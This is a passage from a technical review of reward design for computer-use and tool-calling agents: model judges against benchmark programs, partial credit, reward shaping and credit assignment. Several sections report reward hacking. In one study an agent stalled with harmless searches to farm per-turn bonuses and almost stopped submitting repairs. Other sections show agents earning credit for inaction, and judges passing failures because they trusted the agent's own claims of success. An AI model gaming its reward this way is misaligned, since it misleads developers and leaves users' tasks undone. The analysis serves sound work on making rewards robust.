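Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *CUAAudit*, gave five vision models only the instruction and the final screenshot, and compared their verdicts with those of three desktop benchmarks. GPT-4o agreed with the benchmark on 91 percent of tasks in macOSWorld, 77 percent in OSWorld, which runs on Linux, and 71 percent in Windows Agent Arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89, 79 and 75 percent. When most rollouts fail, a judge can have high agreement even if it cannot recognize success. In a later test by the same researchers, one agent completed 8.4 percent of macOSWorld tasks, so a judge that rejected all its rollouts would have been right 91.6 percent of the time.

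Judges that read the whole rollout still make mistakes. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests judges on 272 OSWorld rollouts labelled by people. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, matched the human labels on 82.0 percent of rollouts under a lenient prompt and 80.1 percent under a strict one. Its passes were more reliable under the strict prompt, where 82.9 percent of them were real successes, compared with 76.8 percent under the lenient one.

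That figure rose to 89.8 percent when a verdict was accepted only if all three judgments from two models agreed. The published rates imply that the three agreed on about 178 of the 272 rollouts, so more than a third received no score. A developer can replace those rollouts with new ones, but the discarded tasks may be the ones the agent most needs to practice.

Of the 53 GLM-4.5V errors that the researchers examined, 35 came from faulty reasoning or misread screenshots. In one, the judge passed a rollout in which the agent had crossed out all but the last few characters of a line of text. Only one error arose because the screenshots lacked the evidence, in a task to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. However, the people who labelled the rollouts also worked from recordings, so they may have missed failures that did not appear on screen.

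Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran a larger test, with 27 judges and 1,019 rollouts from web, phone and desktop tasks. Three people labelled each rollout, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. On the 284 hardest rollouts, most of which had divided the human labellers, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time and the average judge 52 percent, barely better than chance. The judges tended to pass failed rollouts because they relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screen. In the refund task, a confident "I have refunded $40" could lead such a judge to pass the rollout even if the payment page showed an error.

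A rubric can reduce this bias. Rosset and colleagues compared three judges on 106 web rollouts labelled by outside annotators. Two of them, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, don't use a rubric. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots.

| Judge and underlying model | Agreement with people | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly failed |
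|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 48% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 64% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 8% | 31% |

The two older judges improved with the newer model, but the Universal Verifier was still well ahead of them when all three used it. Its rate of false passes was low partly because it was strict, and it rejected nearly a third of the real successes. It wrongly passed only 1 percent of failures on another set of 140 rollouts, but the researchers had refined the verifier on that set, so the results in the table are a fairer test.

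People are an imperfect standard too. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or the reasoning may simply have persuaded them.

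The choice of judge can halve a reported success rate. On one set of 594 rollouts, the agent's success rate was 74.6 percent under WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9 percent under the Universal Verifier.

### VeriCUA: training a judge to inspect the software

In 2026, two research groups each gave the name VeriCUA to its own judge, which takes actions to inspect a task's result. Sun, Yu and colleagues, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, use an existing model with written instructions. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, train their judge, arguing that nobody can tell how useful an inspection will be until it is done.

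The system has two parts. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The rollout passes if every check is satisfied and fails if any is violated. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, a second model that clicks through the software as the agent left it and reports what it finds. The Probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps, and it is instructed not to finish or repair the agent's work.

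The researchers trained only the Judge. It first learned to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, which they kept only if the final verdict matched that of the benchmark's program. They then used reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks, with the program's verdict as the correct answer and these rewards:

| Judge's verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
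|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Undecided or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when an inspection is worthwhile. If the Judge would be right with probability *q* from the recording alone, an immediate verdict scores an average of 1.7*q* − 0.7. If an inspection raises that probability to *r*, the verdict scores an average of *r* − 0.3. An inspection that makes the verdict 95 percent reliable is therefore worthwhile whenever the Judge has less than about a 79 percent chance of being right from the recording alone.

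GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, which made it unsuitable for training the Judge. The Judge starts from whatever state the agent left, including unsaved edits that a rerun might not reproduce, and the Probe's clicks can alter that state. Training therefore used one verification per end state, with the average reward over a batch of different end states as the baseline.

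The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched those of the benchmarks' programs. All the judges except GPT-5.4 use the same 4-billion-weight model. The first three judges are passive, meaning they read only the recording.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL | 61.8 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| DigiRL | 63.7 | 68.3 | 57.8 | 63.2 |
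| ZeroGUI | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| VeriCUA, untrained | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| VeriCUA, untrained, with GPT-5.4 as Judge | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| VeriCUA, trained | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The trained Judge was about nine points more accurate on average than the best passive judge. On OSWorld it only matched GPT-5.4, though it is presumably a far smaller model. Its lead came from phone and web tasks, which its training did not include. Those two tests have only 100 rollouts each, so the 1.3-point gain that training produced on the web tasks could easily be chance.

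When the trained Judge lost the access to the software that the Probe provided, its agreement on OSWorld fell from 82.0 to 74.1 percent. Training made the Judge's requests to the Probe more specific. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation setting that no recorded screen showed. The trained Judge told the Probe to look under Tools and then Options, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. When a request named only the setting, the Probe searched for nine steps without finding it.

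### Training agents on a judge's verdicts

Wang, Lu and colleagues then trained an agent with GRPO on 206 OSWorld tasks, using the trained Judge's verdicts as the pass/fail reward. They tested it on those tasks and on 74 others that involve several applications. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed at least once in four attempts.

| Source of the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 tasks not used in training |
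|---|---|---|
| No training | 123 | 13 |
| ZeroGUI, passive | 127 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, untrained | 128 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained | 132 | 17 |

The most accurate judge produced the best agent, but by only four or five tasks, so this is weak evidence. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on the benchmark's own programs, which would have shown how much the judge's errors hurt performance.

During this run the Judge called for the Probe in only 4.3 percent of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards came from recordings. Its verdicts matched those of the programs 81.4 percent of the time. Its rate of false fails was 4.6 percent, which means most of its errors were false passes.

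A cruder judge can also improve an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026), the judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in all. They trained an existing agent, UI-TARS, on two-thirds of the tasks and used the rest to measure the judge's error rates. For training they used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that learns its baseline with a second network.

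The judge scored about 61 percent of the Linux tasks in that third correctly. It passed 48 percent of the successes and 25 percent of the failures. In *CUAAudit*, the same model had agreed with the benchmarks on 87 percent of macOS, 68 percent of Windows and 73 percent of Linux tasks.

Sumyk and Kosovan tried to correct for these errors. If *v* is the verdict (1 or 0), *f* the share of failures that the judge passes and *m* the share of successes that it fails, the corrected reward is

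(*v* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

With the Linux rates, a pass from the judge scores about 3.3 and a fail about −1.1. A real success then scores 1 on average over the judge's errors, and a real failure scores 0. The success rates below are for agents trained separately for each operating system.

| Reward | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
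| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts raised the average success rate by 12.6 points, and raw verdicts by 7.5. These scores come from the benchmarks' own checks, so the agents had not merely learned to get favorable verdicts from the judge. The advantage over raw verdicts is harder to explain. The correction multiplies every verdict by one constant and subtracts another, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge leaves a policy gradient's average direction unchanged. The additional 5.1 points may reflect larger training steps or chance.

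### Training the judge and the agent together

A fixed judge may become less reliable as the agent improves and reaches unfamiliar screens. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the agent and the judge together. On OSWorld, one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B acts as the agent and another as the judge. The judge rates every step three times, giving +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The step's reward adds the average of these ratings to the program's score for the whole rollout, which is also +1 or −1.

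The judge's reward for each rating is that rating multiplied by the step's reward. Suppose the rollout failed and the judge's ratings for one step were +1, +1 and −1. The step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, so the judge receives −2/3 for each favourable rating and +2/3 for the unfavourable one. This trains the judge to rate steps in line with how the rollout ended. The system also uses the judge's comments on the agent's mistakes to rewrite tasks that the agent almost always passes or almost always fails.

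| What changes during training | Agent, 230 training tasks | Agent, 139 other tasks | Judge, rating steps | Judge, predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 16.1% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Agent and judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 88.7% | 57.6% |
| Agent, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 91.3% | 60.4% |

Most of the agent's improvement came from training it with a fixed judge. Training the judge as well added 1.3 points on the training tasks and 0.2 on the others, which is less than one task out of 139. The judge's improvement is clearer, although a stronger model supplied the correct answers for rating steps. Its score of 60 percent for predicting outcomes is still poor.

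Wang, Xie and colleagues also report that the improved judge's ratings alone trained the agent better than the program's verdicts alone. This would be useful where no program exists, but the judge had itself learned from program verdicts. The advantage may come from more frequent feedback, since the judge rates every step while the program scores only the end.

### Programs first, or judges?

The evidence favours programs wherever they can read the result. Wei and colleagues' repaired programs, described earlier, agreed with people more often than a model judge did. Even programs that a model writes on its own can do better than a passive judge. In tests by Sun, Yu and colleagues, such programs were right in 82.4 percent of cases on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, compared with 78.4 percent for the passive judge. On OSWorld, the figures were 75.9 and 73.4 percent. A program also gives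 the same verdict every time for the same state, and a developer can trace an error to a particular line of code.

However, these comparisons use tasks that suit programs. Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose results their verifiers could inspect, so their figures don't cover tasks such as writing a summary or using a live shop. Benchmark programs also make mistakes, and when one does, a judge that disagrees with it is counted as wrong. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, and either the judge or the benchmark could be wrong in those cases.

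Judges that can act in the software narrow the gap. The one built by Sun, Yu and colleagues was 90.5 percent accurate on AndroidWorld and 79.5 percent on OSWorld when abstentions counted as verdicts of failure. It abstained on about a fifth of the rollouts, and on the rest it was right 95.1 percent of the time on AndroidWorld and 88.7 percent on OSWorld. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites another judge whose accuracy on OSWorld rose from 84.7 to 92.9 percent once it could inspect the software. The same method reached only 65.3 percent in Wang, Lu and colleagues' test, with a 4-billion-weight model and different rollouts, so a published accuracy may not carry over to another setup.

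One judge can score thousands of different tasks, including those on live websites, whereas someone has to write and test each program. But rerunning a program costs almost nothing, while every verdict from a judge costs money. The AppWorld run described earlier would have needed 259,200 verdicts. Sun, Cheng and colleagues consider the most reliable judges too expensive for training at scale. They trained two smaller ones, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, which cost 30 to 60 times less to run and come closest to the accuracy of the expensive models.

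Developers can also combine a program with a judge. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a strong agent attempts each new training task several times, and both the program and the judge score every attempt. The judge can detect flaws the program may miss, such as a chart with the right values but no axis labels. If the two average scores are close, the task can enter the training set. If they differ by more than a set amount, the program is sent back for repair. The judge is therefore used mainly before the agent's training begins.

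## Should an unfinished task earn partial credit?

The programs and judges that score a task usually check several requirements, and a pass/fail reward discards most of the results. In the OpenComputer benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4's failed attempts still passed about 63 percent of their checks on average. A developer could give partial credit for those passed checks, which would let the training algorithm compare rollouts even when none succeeds. However, partial credit can also change which behaviour receives the highest reward.

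### The refund task with partial credit

The simplest form of partial credit is the share of checks that pass. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method for training language models on instructions with several requirements, pays 2/3 for an answer that meets two of three. Applied to the four checks of the refund task, the same rule ranks four unfinished rollouts as follows:

| Rollout | Checks passed | Pass/fail reward | Share of checks | Advantage from the share |
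|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $40, solves the ticket, forgets the log | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Refunds $40 and stops | 1, 4 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Does nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| Refunds $400 and stops | none | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

With a pass/fail reward, this is a zero-signal group. With partial credit, the update favours the rollouts that got furthest.

The third row shows that an agent can earn 0.25 by doing nothing, because the fourth check passes when nothing else has changed. If six rollouts in a group of eight refund $400 and stop, and the other two do nothing, the two idle rollouts each receive an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These are the same advantages as in the earlier group where two rollouts completed the refund, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a lead of 0.25 counts as much as a lead of 1. Doing nothing is better than giving away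 $360, but an agent that learns to do nothing will never discover the right amount.

Another rollout might close the ticket and log the refund without sending the customer any money. It would still pass checks 2, 3 and 4 and earn 0.75, as much as the best rollout in the table.

### Two repairs

One repair is to subtract the score of the initial state, which is 0.25 here. Subtraction alone has no effect in GRPO, because the group average falls by the same amount and every advantage stays the same. The reward also needs a floor at zero. If *s* is the share of checks passed and *s*₀ the share that passes before the agent starts, the repaired reward is

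max(0, (*s* − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₀)).

The other fix is to add a gate, so that the agent earns partial credit only if it has made a particular required change. For this task, the natural change to require is the $40 refund.

| Rollout | Share of checks | Initial score subtracted | Gated on the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund and ticket, no log | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Refund only | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
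| Ticket and log, no refund | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $400 refund only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both repairs stop rewarding inaction. Only the gate also stops rewarding an agent that closes the ticket without refunding the money, because subtraction lets one passed check make up for another that failed. But the gate gives no reward until the agent issues a correct refund. If the agent always requests the wrong amount, $400, every reward is zero and the group again provides no training signal. The gate is therefore useful only if the agent already makes the required change some of the time.

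Both repairs also give the $400 refund the same reward as doing nothing. A developer could penalize harmful changes, but that would again reward an agent for staying idle whenever its attempts usually go wrong.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that can guide an agent without changing which policy is best. The developer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state *s*. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

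γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding this reward to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the developer chooses.

For a rollout that ends, the proof needs only a sum. If the rollout passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_T, the extra rewards add up to

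Σ γᵗ [γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ)] = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel in the sum. If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

In the refund task, let γ be 1 and let the potential be the fraction of the three required changes that is in place. Issuing the refund earns 1/3 and solving the ticket earns another 1/3, but reopening the ticket subtracts 1/3, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly reopening and solving it. When the rollout ends, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts all the partial credit the agent has accumulated.

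Many common bonuses break this condition. A reward of 0.1 for every valid tool call is never subtracted later, so longer rollouts earn more. If an agent gets a bonus for solving a ticket but no equal penalty for reopening it, it can collect the bonus twice. A length penalty adds up to different totals for rollouts with different numbers of steps. Rewarding the share of checks passed at the end also breaks the condition, because the final state keeps its potential. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences in potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

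Shaping that satisfies the theorem has no effect in GRPO when each rollout receives a single advantage computed from its total reward. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same −Φ(*s*₀) to each total, and subtracting the group average removes it. Any bonus that does change the update therefore falls outside the theorem's guarantee. Potentials can still help algorithms that use each step's reward separately.

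Breaking the condition is sometimes harmless. The share of checks passed is highest when the task is complete, so an agent that completes every task every time is optimal under both partial credit and pass/fail. The two rewards can rank agents that fall short differently. Under partial credit, an agent that always refunds the money and solves the ticket but never writes the log averages 0.75, while one that completes the whole task 70 percent of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.70. Partial credit therefore ranks the first agent higher, although it never completes the task and would score 0 under pass/fail.

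### Easy checks and hard checks

Partial credit also changes which part of a task the agent learns first. Suppose a task has *m* checks that pass independently, and a separate logit controls each check's probability *p* of passing. With partial credit, the slope of the expected reward with respect to a check's logit is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. With pass/fail, it is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the chance that all the other checks pass. Before GRPO's division, partial credit therefore gives a check a larger slope than pass/fail does only if that chance is below 1/*m*, which is 25 percent for four checks.

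If a task has an easy check that passes 90 percent of the time and a hard one that passes 5 percent, partial credit gives the easy check a slope of 0.045 and the hard one 0.024. Pass/fail gives them slopes of 0.0045 and 0.043, so nearly all of its effect is on the hard check, where improvement is needed. But pass/fail leaves 69 percent of groups of eight attempts without a signal, compared with 30 percent under partial credit. In many of the additional groups that get a signal under partial credit, the attempts differ only on the easy check.

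*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested this trade-off by training models to produce outputs that met two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only when both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, models sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases with a similar imbalance, models learned both quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

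### One update on retail tasks

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It used retail tasks whose results a program can read entirely from the database. The agent was Qwen3-14B, trained with GRPO and LoRA.

For each of five random seeds, the researchers collected one batch of rollouts from the untrained model, with six attempts at each of eight tasks. They then trained several copies of the model on that same batch, changing only the reward or how they spread it over the rollout. One copy received a pass/fail reward. Another received the share of the required database changes that the rollout had made, so a rollout that did nothing scored 0. A third received this share rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1.

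The table shows the average share of required changes that each copy made correctly on 19 other tasks.

| Training | Average share correct | Difference from untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | |
| Pass/fail | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Partial credit | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Partial credit, three levels | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Partial credit, only on turns that made progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Partial credit, only on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.016 |

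Partial credit beat pass/fail by 0.079. Training with partial credit improved the model on four of the five seeds, while training with pass/fail made it worse on four. A score with only three levels kept 96 percent of that advantage, so a developer may only need to distinguish a half-finished task from one the agent barely started.

The measure in the table favours the second copy because it resembles the partial-credit reward that copy trained on. Complete success is a fairer test, and the second copy also did best on it. It completed 40.3 percent of tasks, compared with 35.1 percent for the copy trained on pass/fail and 36.7 percent for the model before training.

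With partial credit, an average of 90 percent of groups had differing rewards and were therefore usable, compared with 65 percent under pass/fail. This alone can't explain why pass/fail made the model worse, since a group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update. A possible reason is that the trainer cut every update down to the same maximum size, so the pass/fail copy took an equally large step based on fewer groups, in a noisier direction.

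The evidence covers a single policy update. Zhou and colleagues stopped there because each copy would then generate its own rollouts, and the comparison would mix the effect of the reward with the effect of different data. But in practice an agent trains for dozens or hundreds of updates, and one bad step can average out. The experiment also used only five seeds, and the 95 percent interval for the advantage of 0.079 runs from 0.009 to 0.149. When the researchers retested four of the trained models under the same settings, the models' scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. To cancel part of this noise, the researchers compared only models tested in the same batch.

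The advantage of partial credit shrank with weaker agents, to 0.048 with Qwen3-8B over three seeds and to nothing with a 4-billion-weight model. Partial credit can't rank attempts that achieve nothing, and the 4-billion-weight model completed the necessary lookups and changes in only 24 percent of rollouts, compared with about 70 percent for the 14B model.

### Why concentrating the credit hurt

The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment on the same rollouts. Standard GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every turn. Zhou and colleagues instead applied it only to the turns that brought the database closer to the right state. This lowered the result by 0.053 compared with applying it evenly, and the result was worse on all five seeds. Applying the advantage to randomly chosen turns was about as bad, so choosing the turns that made progress had no visible benefit.

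Their explanation is that the reward covers too few of the necessary steps. In 98 percent of rollouts, all the measurable progress came on one turn, the final write to the database, but success took a chain of five to eight tool calls, most of which only read records. In the refund task, the agent has to find the customer and look up order 1042 before it can request the refund. Those lookups change nothing in the database, so a reward based on changes gives them no credit, even though the refund request depends on the order number they return. A check of the successful rollouts confirmed that the final write always used values from earlier lookups.

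The verifier in such a task reveals progress on one of five to eight steps, or 12 to 20 percent of the chain. In a small simulation that varied this share, concentrated credit outperformed even credit only once the verifier revealed about 80 percent of the chain.

In a repeat of the concentration experiment on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls whose checker examines the state after every turn, concentrated credit again did worse, by 3.6 percentage points over eight seeds. With ToolACE-2-8B, a model from another family, the loss was 4.8 points over 32 seeds. A further test held the total credit constant. The loss was largest when all the credit went to one turn, smaller when the credit was spread over the turns the checker could assess, and gone when it was spread over every tool call. The coverage result is therefore better supported than the comparison between partial credit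 and pass/fail, which rests on the retail tasks alone. However, every test covered only a single update, and the result doesn't rule out a learned model that can recognise useful lookups.

### Longer runs with both rewards

Other researchers have compared the rewards over full training runs. *VICT* (2026), a method for assigning credit in long tasks, compares two agents on τ-bench, one that learned only from the outcome and one that received a reward for each condition the verifier checks. *OceanCoder* (2026) trains a model to write ocean engineering simulations and uses four reward levels, based on whether the program runs, delivers a usable model and meets the engineering requirements. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewards a model according to how many of the required proofs a checker accepts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

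| Task | Pass/fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| *VICT*, retail | 77.6 | 88.6 |
| *VICT*, airline | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| *OceanCoder*, simulations | 46.5 | 51.4 |
| *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL*, writing code | 71.0 | 93.5 |
| *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL*, repairing annotations | 75.2 | 76.7 |

Partial credit did better in every row, though by very different amounts. In the last two rows, only the reward differed between the training settings for each task. The paper attributes the large gap on the code-writing task to groups in which every attempt failed but could still be ranked by the number of accepted proofs.

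In *OceanCoder*, the model scored 46.8 percent after pass/fail training, about the same as before. Partial credit raised the share of groups that provided a training signal only from 26.9 to 32.4 percent, so about two-thirds still provided none. Programs that ran and produced a loadable model but failed the engineering requirements received a score of 0.4, and about a fifth of the training attempts were in this category.

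### Evidence that seems to favour pass/fail

The ThinkingBox run raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by about nine points with pass/fail rewards alone, which is the clearest evidence that partial credit isn't necessary. There was no matching run with partial credit, so the result doesn't show which reward would have worked better.

*BIRD-RL* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested additional rewards directly on an agent that repairs faulty database queries. The agent receives a broken SQL statement and a description of the problem, runs its own statements to investigate, and submits a corrected version, which a set of tests scores. Training began with two stages of imitation and one of single-turn reinforcement learning, followed by a final stage on complete interactions with the database. The researchers ran this final stage with four different rewards and measured success on 500 benchmark tasks.

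| Reward in the final stage | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Final stage omitted | 40.6% |
| Tests only | 44.4% |
| Tests, plus credit if the query runs and uses the right tables and columns | 42.8% |
| Tests, plus a model judge's score | 41.4% |
| Tests, plus a rubric for running queries and identifying known bugs | 42.0% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that an accurate reward matters more than a frequent one, and they describe the best-performing reward as sparse. But that reward is the fraction of tests passed, which is a form of partial credit. Their experiment compares partial credit for correct results with extra credit for signs of progress and includes no run with a pass/fail reward.

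The extra credit never exceeded 0.2, and a rollout received it only if it passed no tests. It could still have a large influence because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group fails every test, only the extra credit differs, and the division turns a gap of 0.1 into full-sized advantages. The agent then learns from queries that run without an error or score well with the judge. But the losses amount to 8 to 15 tasks out of 500, so the evidence is only suggestive.

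### Partial credit when tools fail

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained agents to recover when tools time out, return errors or become unavailable. Many of these attempts fail, so the researchers gave unfinished tasks a limited reward:

*R* = 0.3 × (required actions matched / total required actions) × *r*.

The factor *r* is normally 1, but it drops to 0.5 or 0 if the agent keeps repeating itself. A completed task earns *r* multiplied by an efficiency factor, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for every step beyond 12, to a minimum of 0.3. An agent that made two of three required changes without repeating itself would earn 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. For the same amount of repetition, an unfinished task never earns more than a finished one. The 0.3 cap on partial credit also changes the earlier comparison between two imperfect agents, because the agent that always skips the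 log would average 0.2, far below the one that completes the task 70 percent of the time.

Without the partial term, the reward did not vary on 38 percent of the training tasks. This measures how often partial credit could make a difference, but not how much it improves the agent. With failures injected, the trained 4B model solved 26.4 percent of unfamiliar retail tasks, up from 20.1 percent. The training also used a curriculum and written advice on recovery, and each model was trained only once, so the contribution of partial credit is unknown.

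The reward also counts matching actions instead of correct results. An agent that takes a different route still gets full credit if it reaches the right state, but if it fails near the end, it may earn less than an agent that followed the expected path.

### Bonuses that depend on the outcome

An ungated bonus can go badly wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a model with 3 billion weights to repair software. The outcome reward was 10 for a working repair, 0 for one that failed the tests, −1 for an empty one and −2 for never submitting. The agent could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for well-formatted tool calls that ran successfully.

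With a limit of 15 turns, an agent could collect up to 6 points in bonuses, lose 2 for not submitting, and end with 4. An agent that submitted a faulty repair after five turns could earn at most 2. During training, the agent learned to exploit this loophole by running harmless search commands until it reached the limit, and the share of rollouts that ended with a submission fell from 47.6 to 1.4 percent.

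Sun, Li and colleagues then gave the bonuses only if the agent submitted a repair that changed something. The submission rate rose to 93.8 percent after 75 updates, then fell to 80.6 percent after 100. But the agent solved 0.2 percent of the benchmark's tasks both before and after training, so it had learned to submit more often without getting better at repairing software. When the bonuses required a working repair, submissions rose more slowly because the agent rarely qualified.

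In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a gate useful with an agent that could already solve many tasks. The agent writes a plan before calling several tools at once, and earns a bonus if the plan respects the order in which the tools depend on each other. The gate multiplies this bonus by the score for the final outcome, so the agent gets no bonus when that score is zero.

| Reward | ToolBench | API-Bank |
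|---|---|---|
| Plan bonus with the gate | 49.66% | 24% |
| Plan bonus without the gate | 40.56% | 20% |
| No plan bonus | 44.56% | 18% |

On ToolBench, using the bonus without the gate was worse than using no bonus. An agent can write a consistent plan that leaves out a tool the task needs, and an ungated bonus still rewards that plan. The differences on API-Bank are one to three tasks out of 50, too few to be strong evidence.

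*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a model that judges written answers using search tools. The model earns a bonus for choosing the right tool only when its final judgment is correct. It searched too much when the bonus did not depend on a correct judgment, and too little when there was no bonus. The model never changes the state of any software, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that do.

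If an agent earns bonuses only for complete success, they provide no signal in a group where every rollout fails, because they are all zero. They can only rank successful attempts. To get a signal from failures, the bonuses have to be conditional on something the agent achieves earlier, such as a correct refund or a repair that changes the code.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they don't all test the same kind of partial credit. Where partial credit helped, it mostly rewarded parts of the result that a program had confirmed, such as correct database fields or accepted proofs. The additions that hurt in *BIRD-RL* and in the software-repair study rewarded signs of effort, such as a query that ran or a well-formed tool call. An agent can produce these without getting any closer to the result.

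Whether partial credit helps also depends on the agent's starting ability. If the agent already completes a task with four checks more than a quarter of the time, and the checks are independent, pass/fail scoring rewards improvement on every check more than partial credit does. Qwen3.8-27B began with an average success rate of about 52 percent in ThinkingBox. Zhou and colleagues started with an agent that completed 36.7 percent of its test tasks, but a third of its pass/fail groups still had no signal, so there were many tasks that it nearly always failed or nearly always passed, which the average doesn't show.

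ThinkingBox avoided this problem by selecting tasks of suitable difficulty and replacing zero-signal groups. It also made 50 updates with 144 rollouts each, whereas Zhou and colleagues made one update with 48. Partial credit added much less because every group provided a signal and the many updates averaged out the noise. But this selection removed the hardest tasks, where a partial reward for confirmed changes would have helped most.

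## Which steps of a long task should the score reward?

The reward, whether pass/fail or partial, is usually one number for the whole rollout. The agents in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* take dozens of steps, with up to 131,000 tokens of context, before a test suite returns 1 or 0. The trainer then applies the same advantage to every token the agent wrote. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of the outcome is due to each action.

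### One advantage for every step

In the earlier group of eight refund rollouts, a correct lookup of the order receives −0.58 in a failed rollout, and a needless search of the help pages would receive +1.73 in a successful one. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that failed rollouts routinely contain steps almost identical to those in successful ones.

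Over enough rollouts these errors cancel. The needless search gets zero credit on average because rollouts with it pass about as often as rollouts without it, while the lookup gets positive credit because rollouts with it pass more often. But this averaging takes many rollouts. If half the rollouts include the lookup and it raises their success rate from 20 to 30 percent, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 rollouts. The ThinkingBox run made fewer than 40 attempts per task, so it depended on similar actions recurring across tasks.

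### How tool calls collect negative credit

The errors can also be biased in one direction. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines this in models that solve mathematics problems with a tool that runs code. It studies a variant of GRPO that counts a rollout's reward once per turn when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantages then sum to zero over all the turns, but not over the tool calls.

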